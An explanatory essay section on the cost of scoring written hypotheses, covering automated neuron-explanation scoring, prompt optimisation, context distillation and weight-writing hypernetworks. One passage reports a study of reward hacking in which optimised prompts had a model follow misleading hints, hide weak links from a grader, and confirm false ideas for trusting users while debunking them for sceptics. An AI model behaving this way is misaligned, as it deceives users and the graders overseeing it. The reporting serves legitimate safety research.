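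### Explaining neurons

A neuron in a language model produces a number, called its activation, for every token the model processes. Some neurons have high activations on a recognisable kind of text, such as legal language or the names of cities. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to put this into words for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. For each neuron, the procedure was:

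1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text, pick the 20 with the highest activations, and have GPT-4 write a short explanation of what they have in common.
2. Give GPT-4 only this explanation and a new piece of text, and have it predict the activation of each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The explanation is the hypothesis text Z, the new text is x, the activations are y, and the reader is GPT-4 in the second step, which interpretability researchers call the simulator. The simulator gives a probability to each number on the scale, and its prediction is the probability-weighted average. If it gives 0 and 8 a probability of one half each, it predicts an activation of 4.

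A correlation of 1 means the two sets of activations rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Correlation is more forgiving than log likelihood, because doubling every prediction doesn't change the score. The score also has no equivalent of Prior(Z), so an explanation could score well in a way no person would understand. However, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

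Most neurons have low activations on most text, so a random sample may contain nothing to predict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual remedy of scoring each explanation on five texts with very high activations and five random ones. This makes the scores less noisy but biases them towards the neuron's strongest responses.

Most of the explanations were poor. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a score of at least 0.8, and calls the procedure "quite compute intensive". *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts the average score at 0.151. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's, and scores fell sharply when the models being explained were larger.

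Bills and colleagues also ran a more direct test, replacing a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measuring how much the model's output changed. This takes so much computation that they mostly used the correlation instead.

They got much higher scores by explaining a weighted combination of neurons instead of a single neuron. GPT-4 explained the combination and predicted its activations, and they then adjusted the weights to match the predictions more closely. They could use gradients for this because the predictions stay fixed while the weights change. For one layer, the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's individual neurons. The method can't be used for tasks such as predicting elections or labelling dogs, where the labels can't be changed to fit the hypothesis.

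### What each score costs

The simulator can make its predictions for a text one token at a time, or the prompt can contain the whole text with a placeholder beside each token, so that a single forward pass gives every prediction. The second method takes much less computation, but it needs the model's probabilities for tokens within its prompt, which the companies selling the best closed models don't provide.

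Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, looked for a way to score explanations with less compute. They wanted to explain features, which are combinations of neurons found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features tend to be easier to explain than neurons, but one layer can have hundreds of thousands of features.

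Their main idea was to ask easier questions. In detection, the reader is given a passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the reader predicts whether the marked ones fit the explanation. The table gives their estimates for scoring one explanation of each of 100,000 features on 100 passages of 32 tokens each. The middle column is the input divided by the 3,200 tokens in those passages.

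| Method | Input tokens per explanation | Input tokens per token of text | Price with Llama 70B | Price with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 5.3 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 6.1 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 33 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 155 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The hypothesis is a very small part of this input. In an earlier version of the same project, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that an explanation averaged about 30 tokens. Most of the rest is instructions and worked examples, which teach the reader how to do the task and are the same for every feature. Paulo and colleagues calculate that a program could cache between 70% and 91% of the input, depending on the method, but they don't include this saving in their prices. If we count only uncached tokens, simulating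 all at once takes 3.2 times as many as fuzzing, rather than 5.4 times.

The model being explained is the equivalent of a trained network here, and it is always right because its own activations are the labels. One such model was Llama 3.1 8B, which needs about 16 billion operations per token. At two operations per weight, the 70-billion-weight reader needs about 740 billion operations for each token of text under detection and 4.6 trillion under all-at-once simulation. Reading one explanation therefore takes roughly 50 to 290 times as much computation as running the whole model, which computes all of its features in the same pass. The reader's size accounts for about a ninefold difference, and the long prompts account for the rest.

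The difference is bigger in EleutherAI's own prices from July 2024. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five passages per feature, detection or fuzzing cost $2,540 per million features and simulation cost $96,000. The simulation price looks too high because it seems to be based on 1,598 output tokens per feature, while the measured output was about 74. With 74 tokens, it would be around $73,000.

### What the cheap scores miss

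Paulo and colleagues asked people to judge 81 explanations against 700 passages and compared their ratings with each method's scores. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection therefore did about as well as simulation, which takes more compute, although 81 explanations are too few to rank the three methods reliably.

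Detection gives a perfect score to an explanation that describes the right passages but the wrong word in them. Fuzzing can give a high score to an explanation that names the right words but omits the context they need. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both methods.

Neither method is good at catching explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every passage where the feature is active. It is wrong about "the bus stop", but a few random passages are unlikely to contain that phrase. Exposing the mistake requires passages that closely resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature, and these are harder to find. When EleutherAI inspected individual results, fuzzing also failed badly on the passages with wrongly marked tokens, which should reveal a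 bad explanation.

Two other methods tested by Paulo and colleagues are closer to the ideas in earlier sections. One is surprisal, which measures how much a passage's log likelihood rises when a language model reads the explanation first instead of a dummy explanation. A good explanation should raise it more on passages where the feature is active. Surprisal had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings and agreed least with the other methods. Paulo and colleagues think their setup could be improved, so this isn't strong evidence against log likelihood as a score.

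The other is embedding, in which a small model with 400 million weights turns the explanation and the passage into two lists of numbers, and a program compares them. This compiles the hypothesis almost completely, because the model processes each explanation and each passage only once, and applying any explanation to any passage then takes only a few thousand operations. Embedding costs about $50 per 100,000 features, less than a tenth of the price of detection with Llama 70B. But its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32, and a model with 7 billion weights did little better. Processing the explanation and the passage separately seems to lose much of the explanation's meaning.

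### Writing new texts instead of reading old ones

Another way to test an explanation is to have a language model write passages that fit it, then run the neuron on them. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC that compares the neuron's average response to these passages with its average response to unrelated text. The language model only has to write a few passages for each explanation, and running the neuron on them takes almost no compute.

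SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions in a test with artificial "neurons" whose correct descriptions were known, and about 67% when the researchers added noise or restricted the text it could learn from. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures are somewhat inflated, because the search used text from the same dataset as the descriptions.

This approach can also miss explanations that are too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "don't stop" and the explanation is "the word 'stop'". The model might write only sentences containing "don't stop", and the explanation would appear to be perfect. The approach also needs a label for each new text the model writes. Running the neuron on the text provides one, but this doesn't work for a fixed dataset like D, because nobody knows the correct labels for questions a model has just made up.

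MAIA, an AI agent that runs its own experiments on image networks, produced a result similar to Barnes's husky example. Its developers used it on a network trained to recognise dog breeds in photographs with misleading backgrounds. MAIA found neurons that responded to a single breed whatever the background. A simple classifier using only these neurons was more accurate on the test photographs than one using all the neurons. The readable descriptions helped to choose which parts of the network to trust, while the network still processed the photographs, much as in Barnes's suggestion of a network with notes on its parts.

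### A smaller reader trained for the job

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce wanted to describe all 458,752 neurons of this type in Llama 3.1 8B, with separate descriptions for high positive and high negative activations. They had a language model write 25 candidates for each. One neuron's candidates included "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.08, and a list of word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86.

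This comes to about 23 million candidates, each scored on 25 passages. Prompted simulation, even the all-at-once version, was too slow because it needed a large model and a long prompt. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to read a description and a passage and output the activations directly. The fine-tuned model needs no instructions, worked examples or placeholders. Fine-tuning compiled the instructions for applying a hypothesis into the weights, while the hypothesis itself remained text.

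The whole project cost about $21,100, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Scoring cost $5,174, or roughly $23 per 100,000 candidates, and writing the candidates cost three times as much. After adjusting for text length, scoring was around a hundred times cheaper than Paulo and colleagues' estimate for all-at-once simulation with Llama 70B, although this compares the cost of rented processors with the prices of a commercial service.

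They also trained a model on the best descriptions found so far, which reduced the number of candidates needed. Fifty candidates from this model were as good as about 150 from the original model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) has since trained models to describe their own features, and found that a model describes its own features better than other models do, even more capable ones. This makes candidates easier to find, but each one still needs a score. Transluce has released a newer simulator for scoring, which also reads an explanation with each text.

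The simulator that uses less compute has an important weakness for imitative generalisation, because it was trained to predict the neurons' true activations, whereas f is supposed to learn what a person would predict from the text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator could learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people, and then give higher scores to descriptions that use them. They propose collecting predictions from people and training the simulator on those, which would make it very similar to f.

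An expert spent six hours describing 100 neurons, trying about three descriptions for each and checking them against the simulator. These descriptions scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.61 for the automated ones. When a prompted 70-billion-weight model replaced the fine-tuned simulator, the human descriptions scored 0.34 and the automated ones 0.38. The prompted model had no training on this kind of description, so the automated descriptions' advantage probably doesn't depend only on the fine-tuned simulator. But it could still come from trying 25 candidates instead of three, and neither test measures whether people would make the same predictions.

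### High scores without a hypothesis

A high score is evidence for a hypothesis only if the reader uses the hypothesis. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a simple rule that doesn't use the explanation can beat a language model on several public datasets.

One of these datasets comes from Neuronpedia, a website that stores explanations of features and their scores. Its passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and the software usually cuts them so that the strongest activation is on the ninth token. In fuzzing, the ninth token is therefore nearly always marked in the correct examples and hardly ever in the wrong ones. A rule that accepts a passage whenever the ninth token is marked was 97.9% accurate over 500 features, with correct and wrong examples weighted equally. The language models that read the explanations were 83.8% accurate.

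Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the wrong examples were marked at random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0%, and its advantage could be due to chance. A second rule, which counts the reconstructed marks but ignores their positions, reached 96.9%.

The original simulation scores have a similar problem. In a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's data, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting that the neuron is active throughout those five and inactive everywhere else gives a higher correlation, 0.227. GPT-4 couldn't see this order, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 doesn't require much understanding of the neuron.

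Chen didn't find that these shortcuts put features in the wrong order, and the language models rarely followed the ninth-token rule on the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. The risk is greater for a reader trained on such data. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens would be active, given the explanation. It scored 0.526 on new features, while the same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83% as much. On ordinary text cut at random positions, the version with explanations fell to 0.193.

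The learned likelihood model f could fail in the same way. If an example contains a clue that reveals its label, f can predict well without using Z, and its predictions will then give the search little basis for choosing between texts. Training on human answers helps only if the people giving them can't see the clue.

Giving the reader the wrong explanations is a good way to check whether its score depends on them. On the randomly cut text, Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of possible answers instead of writing text. It scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them between features. A prompted Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 0.194 and 0.019. So both models were using the explanations. Checking every explanation would double the number of evaluations, but checking a sample would be enough.

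Jev costs more to use when the question asks for more detail. With the same number of passages as Paulo and colleagues used, simulation costs $2,222 per 100,000 features if Jev rates each token on a ten-point scale, and $931 if it only answers yes or no. Detection costs $58. The 2024 estimates for Llama 70B were higher, at $3,600 for simulation and $588 for detection, but most models have become cheaper since then.

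*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses detection, fuzzing and a simplified simulation that produces one number per text instead of one per token. According to Chen's summary of the results, the choice of text and the random draw of examples affected the scores more than the architecture did. This is another reason for a search to score all its candidates on the same examples and in the same way.

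### Describing a dataset in words

Neurons are an unusual target because their labels are free and unlimited. Zhong and colleagues searched for sentences that describe a large collection of texts, a problem closer to Christiano's. In their early work, they looked for a statement that is true of more texts in one collection than in another. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) extends this to statistical models that group texts, label them or track changes over time.

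The parameters of these models include statements such as "asks about COVID symptoms", each of which is true or false of a given text. A reader has to judge which. With 100,000 messages and 1,000 candidate statements, judging every combination takes 100 million readings. The statistics are simple once the judgements are made, so almost all of the work is in making them.

To avoid most of these readings, the method starts with a list of numbers in place of each statement. Each text also has a list of numbers. The method multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results to get the degree to which the "statement" applies to the text. This requires no reader, and the method can use gradients to improve the list. Once the list fits the data well, a language model tries to put it into words. If it suggests five wordings for each of ten lists, the reader has 50 statements to judge instead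 of 1,000, and judging those 50 takes 5 million readings.

This deals with one of Barnes's three problems, the lack of a gradient for text. It also avoids leaving the decisions to a black box, provided that the final model uses the reader's judgements and not the original numbers. But there may be no short statement that matches the best list of numbers, in which case putting the numbers into words loses some accuracy, or the search returns a statement that fits only roughly. The paper tests the method on problems with known correct statements, using three types of statistical model and five datasets. These tests can show whether the search finds the correct statement, but there may be no correct statement for real data.

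*Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) is the most direct version of the idea, because it keeps the hypothesis in words throughout. A text replaces a network's weights, and a language model has to read it again for each prediction. The learned text typically describes the pattern in the training data, and people can add what they already know in plain language.

### Translating hypotheses into code

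If a hypothesis can be written as a short program, the reader only has to translate it once. Ellis (2023) used this approach to learn concepts from a few examples. A language model suggested concepts in English and translated each one into a Python program, which then calculated how well the concept fitted the examples.

Suppose someone draws numbers at random from a hidden set between 1 and 100, and the first four are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Two candidate hypotheses are "powers of two", which covers seven numbers, and "even numbers", which covers 50. Each draw has a probability of 1/7 under the first and 1/50 under the second, so after four draws the first candidate's log-likelihood is higher by 4 × log(50/7), or about 7.9 nats. The program computes this in a tiny fraction of a second, and scoring a million examples would take hardly any longer. A candidate like "powers of two except 32" fits slightly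 better than "powers of two" but is a strange thing to think of, so choosing between them requires a prior.

*Hypothesis Search* (2023) applied the same idea to puzzles in which coloured grids change according to an unknown rule. A language model wrote several possible rules in English, turned them into programs, and ran the programs on the example grids to see which gave the right result. Besides being fast, a program gives the same answer every time, so a wrong result can't come from a reader's mistake in applying the rule.

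The program can be a careless translation of the English rule, though. If the program for a good rule contains a mistake, the rule gets a bad score and the search may drop it. More seriously, the program might work because it does something the English text doesn't describe, and people would then approve a different rule from the one the search chose. Someone has to check that the text and program match, at least for the winning rule.

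Many hypotheses can't be translated faithfully into code. A person can apply the earlier rule about wages and elections to a news report, but a program would need someone to extract the wages and dates first. But Huang and colleagues, whose criticism Atkinson and Feucht discuss, argue for code. They say that many of the best-scoring explanations of neurons are extremely vague, and that a stricter form of English would take training to read, so people might as well learn a programming language, where every statement has an exact meaning. This is reasonable for technical readers, but imitative generalisation relies on people judging whether a hypothesis is plausible, and more people can do that with English.

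### Prompts instead of reinforcement learning

A prompt can hold what a model has learned about doing a task, whereas an explanation of a neuron describes something that already exists. Prompt optimisation is therefore a direct alternative to training. The usual training method for such tasks is reinforcement learning, which lets the model try many times and adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Each complete attempt, including any reasoning and tool use, is called a rollout.

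*GEPA* (2025) describes a widely used method of prompt optimisation. A language model reads some rollouts, works out in words what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. The method then tests the new prompt. It keeps prompts that are good in different ways, not just the one with the best average score, and combines their contents.

A failed rollout contains much more information than its score. For example, it might show that the model repeatedly fails to convert units. *GEPA* compares its method of prompt optimisation with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, which was given 24,000 rollouts. GEPA's prompts improved much faster and ended up with a higher score. They also beat MIPROv2, the leading rival prompt optimiser, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems.

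Rollout counts leave out the compute used by the model that reads the rollouts and writes new prompts, and the tokens that the finished prompt adds to the input every time it is used. Prompt optimisation does avoid the compute for updating weights. The comparison also overstates how well prompts work in general if the tasks mostly need skills that the model already has. A model that can already convert units needs only a sentence about doing so, much as a sighted labeller needed only "looks quite like a wolf".

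### When the best strategy is one that people would reject

Biddulph and colleagues used GEPA, a prompt optimiser, to find out what a model learns when its reward is flawed. Such a model may exploit the flaw instead of doing what people wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Reinforcement learning stores the exploit in the weights, where it's hard to see. With prompt optimisation, the exploit has to be in the prompt, so people might be able to read it and remove it.

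They built three environments with deliberate flaws:

- In the first, the model answers multiple-choice questions. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward is for following the hint.
- In the second, simulated users ask about mistaken or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show which users tend to trust the AI, and the reward is for agreeing with those users.
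- In the third, the model links words in a chain, such as ROCK, ROLL and DICE, and then criticises its own links. The AI that marks the work reads this criticism, so admitting a weak link costs marks.

When a prompt made the model exploit the flaw often, the model described the trick in a clear majority of cases. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit it equally often mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The best example is the second environment, where one optimised prompt instructed the model to look up how the user usually treats advice, then debunk the idea for sceptics and confirm it for believers. Models trained with reinforcement learning hardly ever mentioned treating the two groups differently.

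Biddulph and colleagues then had a language model delete the instructions that described the trick. This generally reduced the hacking and improved performance on the real task, while keeping useful advice. The deletion does part of what Prior(Z) would do, but after the search instead of during it. Each run produces only one prompt, so a person could check it. A prior would have to score every candidate, but it could also steer the search away from the trick.

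In two of the three environments, no optimised readable prompt achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be hard to express in words, and that a few large rewrites may work less well than many small changes to the weights. Showing the optimiser examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, so at least some of it arose because the optimiser hadn't found the right words. The reward was for exploiting a flaw, so getting less of it wasn't necessarily bad, but on ordinary tasks developers would want all of the reward.

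A readable prompt can also leave things out. If a model already exploits a flaw before any optimisation, the prompt doesn't need to mention it. In an early version of the word-chain task, for example, the model often skipped the self-criticism without being instructed to. In a few other cases, deleting the main description of a trick left behind innocent-looking phrases that still encouraged it. Both problems arise because a language model has its own tendencies and may respond to the same words differently from a human reader.

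### Which costs the systems avoid

These systems save computation at different points, so their savings aren't directly comparable. The table sets each one beside its main drawback.

| Approach | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and fuzzing | Five to six times cheaper than all-at-once simulation | How strongly a feature responds, and some errors of place or context |
| Embedding | Reading each hypothesis together with each example | About half of the correlation with human ratings |
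| Fine-tuned simulator | Long instructions and a large reader, for a roughly hundredfold saving | Confidence that people would make the same predictions |
| Writing new texts | Reading existing texts | Cases the writer doesn't think of, and any use on fixed datasets |
| Numbers first, words later | Most of the candidates | Patterns with no short description |
| Translation into code | All reading after the translation | Inputs that a short program can't handle |
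| Prompts rewritten from failures | Many of the rollouts | Some of the reward, in two of three environments |

Several of these could work together. A search could use gradients to find a promising pattern, word it in a few ways, and score each wording with a small fine-tuned reader. It would then score only a few candidates, with little compute for each.

The large savings in computation so far came from shorter instructions, smaller readers and fewer candidates. No savings came from applying a long hypothesis more efficiently. An explanation of about 30 tokens adds almost nothing to the computation needed to read a passage, and even a page of instructions adds only a little once cached. A hypothesis of 100,000 tokens would need the same savings, but the reader would still have to attend to the whole hypothesis for every example.

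The systems also use little human labour. Paulo and colleagues used human ratings to check 81 explanations, and Choi and colleagues used six hours of an expert's time. People only checked finished explanations, and none of the systems trained a reader on human predictions. Imitative generalisation would need such predictions throughout the search, so its largest requirement may be a kind of human labour that none of these systems has tried to use.

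## Moving a written hypothesis into weights

Even when a prefix cache holds Z, the model has to attend to all of Z for every example. It could avoid this by learning to answer as if it had read Z, so that its prompt only needs to contain x. The standard method for training it to do this is context distillation. More recently, researchers have trained networks that turn a text into weight changes in a single pass.

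### How context distillation works

Context distillation starts with two copies of the same language model. One copy, the teacher, gets Z and a question x. The other, the student, gets only x. Training then goes like this:

1. Collect questions like those the student will have to answer. They don't need correct labels.
2. Run the teacher on each question and record the probability it gives each label, P(y|x,Z).
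3. Run the student on the same question without Z. This gives P_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the student's weights.
4. Adjust θ to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, leaving the teacher as it is.
5. When the student stops improving, use it without Z.

The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the questions:

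L(θ) = E_x [ Σ_y P(y|x,Z) log ( P(y|x,Z) / P_θ(y|x) ) ].

The loss is zero only if the student gives every label the same probability as the teacher. Suppose the teacher has read the wolf rule and gives "husky" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and "not a husky" 0.1. If the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the loss on this photograph is 0.226 nats. If the student gives them 0.85 and 0.15, the loss is 0.011 nats. The formula doesn't include the correct breed, so a student can also learn a teacher's mistakes.

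Training a model on the text of Z itself would not have the same effect. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. With this list in its prompt, a model assigns a high probability to 64 coming next. Training on the list instead makes the model more likely to count, but doesn't make it likely to begin a new text with 64. Similarly, training on a guide to dog breeds mainly makes a model better at writing guides to dog breeds.

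### Early results

Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, into a model's weights. They used passages from a large collection of text in place of the questions. On many of their tests, the distilled models did about as well as models with the prompt. People who chatted with both versions preferred the one with the prompt about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse.

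*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) applied the method to instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. It compares the method to typing a friend's phone number until it becomes a habit, which is very close to Anderson's example of proceduralisation. In one experiment, the teacher read a task description and four examples, while the student saw only the input. Over ten tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. The student scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after it, which closed about three quarters of the gap, and it processed about an eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

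The teacher can also write out its reasoning while the student learns only the final answer. Snell and colleagues tried this with sums of up to eight digits. A small teacher model got 93% right with written working, and its student went from 0% to 95% without any. This matters for the difference in computation between the two approaches because reasoning about how to apply Z can take more computation than attending to Z. But addition is an unusually favourable case because it has one fixed procedure and unlimited practice questions. When they taught the same skill to a larger, general-purpose model, its accuracy on eight-digit sums without working rose only from 1% to 17%.

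### Networks that write weights

Ordinary context distillation needs a separate training run for each text. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, can replace each run with a single pass. This is like replacing a separate search for each image with one inference network for all images, so a hypernetwork can have an amortisation gap of its own.

Hypernetworks of this kind don't produce a complete new set of weights. They produce a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation), a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. If W is one of these tables of weights, the adapted model uses

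W + BA,

where B has only a few columns and A has equally few rows. The number of columns is the adapter's rank. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 contains about 67 million weights, while B and A together contain about 262,000 at rank 16. A program can add BA to W once, and the model then takes no more computation than it did before.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypernetwork with 309 million weights, built for a language model with 2 billion weights. The language model first reads the text and produces a list of numbers for every token at every layer. The hypernetwork attends to these numbers and outputs an adapter of rank 8 for one matrix in each layer. For a long text, the hypernetwork makes an adapter for each chunk of about 8,000 tokens and joins them into one of higher rank. A Z of 100,000 tokens would need 13 chunks, so its adapter would have rank 104.

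They trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts, most of them paired with ten questions written by another model. The loss is the same as in context distillation, but training updates the hypernetwork instead of the student, so the hypernetwork has to produce good adapters for texts in general. Training took about five days on eight H200 GPUs.

The table shows their results on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Each score is a fraction of the score the same model achieved with the text in its prompt, truncated if it didn't fit.

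| Method | Share of the score with the text | Time per text | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 86% | 0.2 seconds | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84% | 0.6 seconds | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70% | 73 seconds | 79 GB |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds | 60 GB |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds | 7.8 GB |

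The last row shows roughly the best an adapter can do, since nobody would normally know the test question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation on hundreds or thousands of questions would score higher than their hypernetwork but take far longer. Their standard was also fairly easy to meet, because the model scored only 0.34 out of 1 with the text in its prompt. On two other sets of long documents, Doc-to-LoRA kept only about half of the score the model got with the text in its prompt. With a different base model, Mistral 7B, none of the methods for putting long documents into weights did noticeably better than giving the model no document.

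Finding a single fact is much easier. The hypernetwork learned to store a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text of at most 256 tokens, and it still recovered the number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model needed more than 12 gigabytes of additional memory to answer, while the adapted one needed less than 50 megabytes. A hypothesis is more like the documents than the hidden number, because many parts of it can affect the same answer.

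Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Encode Once, Answer Many* that producing each layer's adapter separately is a mistake. Their hypernetwork, CLIK, has about a billion weights and produces adapters for a model with 4 billion. It combines information from all of the model's layers and lets the parts of the adapter influence each other before it outputs them. Without these interactions, its average score fell from 30.0 to 11.4.

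They compared several methods on six sets of questions, and measured time and memory on texts of 2,048 tokens. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that belong in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer that the model gives). The CLIK-B version produces only the part of the adapter that varies most between texts.

| Method | Processing the text (ms) | Stored per text (MB) | Wait for the first token (ms) | Average F1 |
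|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a prefix cache | 182 | 302 | 3.7 | 50.4 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | 282 | 42 | 3.5 | 13.6 |
| CLIK-B | 204 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 26.4 |
| CLIK | 427 | 42 | 3.5 | 30.0 |

The model averaged 16.8 without any text, so CLIK's adapters provided about 39% of the benefit of the text. The retrained Doc-to-LoRA did worse than no text, which looks very different from the results Charakorn and colleagues report. Most of the difference seems to come from how the model phrases its answers. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the retrained Doc-to-LoRA had a recall of 79%, against 90% with the text in the prompt, but its precision was 20%, against 67%. It usually gave the right fact but added words it had been asked to leave out. This would be a serious fault in scoring a hypothesis, because a model that tends to give long answers assigns a low probability to a short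 correct label.

The adapters save a lot of memory but hardly any time on a single question, because loading the model's weights takes most of the time either way. When 32 requests used 32 different texts, CLIK produced 8,300 tokens per second, compared with 5,200 for cached text. A program that scores one hypothesis on many examples would probably gain less, since all its requests can share one cache.

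### The remaining shortfall

Separate training runs don't reliably solve the accuracy problem either. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each text its own adapter of rank 64 and trained it on 1,000 generated questions, ten times over. They tested each adapter on real questions about its text. The first two rows of the table use story summaries, which average 731 tokens, and the last two use SQuAD passages, which average 159 tokens.

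| Texts and model size | No text | Adapter | Text in the prompt | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 0.5 billion weights | 12.3 | 30.2 | 39.6 | 66% |
| Stories, 7 billion weights | 14.4 | 36.8 | 55.0 | 55% |
| Passages, 0.5 billion weights | 9.6 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 84% |
| Passages, 7 billion weights | 22.0 | 57.0 | 85.4 | 55% |

The larger model kept a smaller share because it was much better at using the text in its prompt. With only two model sizes, it isn't clear whether this is a trend. But the adapters lost a substantial part of the texts' content, even though these texts are less than a hundredth as long as the Z in the worked case.

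These figures apply when the right adapter for each question is already known. Zheng and colleagues also tested a system that had to select from the stored adapters for each question, and its scores were lower still. This problem doesn't arise with only one chosen hypothesis.

### When distillation pays for itself

Suppose a developer distils the 100,000-token Z from the worked case using 10,000 questions, and the student sees each question once. The teacher reads Z once, stores it in a cache, and answers the questions with about 2.0 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training the student takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ more, at six operations per weight per token, for a total of about 4.1 × 10¹⁸. Without the cache, the teacher alone would need 2.7 × 10²⁰. Zheng and colleagues found that caching reduced the operations for distillation by a factor of about 22 on texts of 4,000 tokens.

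The number of uses needed to offset this depends on what the student replaces. In the last row, the teacher writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the student learns to answer immediately.

| What the student replaces | Operations to distil | Operations saved per use | Uses needed to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading Z | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | about 150 |
| Z in a prefix cache | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | about 31,000 |
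| Z in a prefix cache, plus reasoning | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 9.4 × 10¹⁴ | about 13,000 |

Compared with reading a cached Z, distillation saves computation overall only after more uses than there were training questions. The teacher has to attend to Z once for each training question, each later use of the student avoids the same amount of work, and training the student takes further computation. Distillation would need about 1.1 million uses to make up for this computation with a three-page Z, because attending to so short a text takes little work, and about 12,000 with a Z of a million tokens.

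Ten thousand questions may also be too few. Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 for texts of 731 tokens. If the number needed grew in proportion to the text's length, a Z of 100,000 tokens would need about 137,000 questions and about 430,000 uses to break even. Nobody seems to have measured how the number grows with length.

These numbers aren't a problem for the winning text, Z*. If D* contains a million questions, answering them with a cached Z* takes about 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations. Distilling Z* first and then using the student takes about 7.5 × 10¹⁹, a little over a third as many.

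Distilling every candidate during the search makes much less sense. A search that scores each of 1,000 candidates on 10,000 examples needs about 2.0 × 10²¹ operations with caching. Distilling each candidate on 10,000 questions first would raise the total to about 4.8 × 10²¹. If those questions came from the examples to be scored, distillation would also be pointless, because the teacher would already have computed every probability the search needs.

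Distillation could save computation for two finalists that have to run on all million examples. But the prior can only determine the choice between them if the scores are accurate to within a few nats over all of D, which is a few millionths of a nat per example. A student is very unlikely to match its teacher that closely.

### Whether hypernetworks change this

A hypernetwork makes it practical to compile every candidate. Suppose that producing an adapter takes as much computation again as reading Z, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations. After about 200 uses, the adapter would take less total computation than a cached text. Scoring 1,000 candidates on 10,000 examples each would take about 7.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 37% as many as with caching.

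Zheng and colleagues use a trick that could save far more computation. They let the unmodified model process the question and switch the adapter on only when the answer begins. This lowered the average score on the stories very slightly and didn't lower it on the passages. Every adapter can then share the same processed question, so in a search the model could process each x once for all 1,000 candidates and then process only the label for each candidate. If a label is five tokens long, processing it takes 0.7 trillion operations instead of the 201 trillion for a cached evaluation. The whole search would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, almost all of them to produce the adapters. Nobody seems to have tested this combination with a hypernetwork, and it would be difficult for the adapter to bring in everything relevant from Z over the few tokens in the label.

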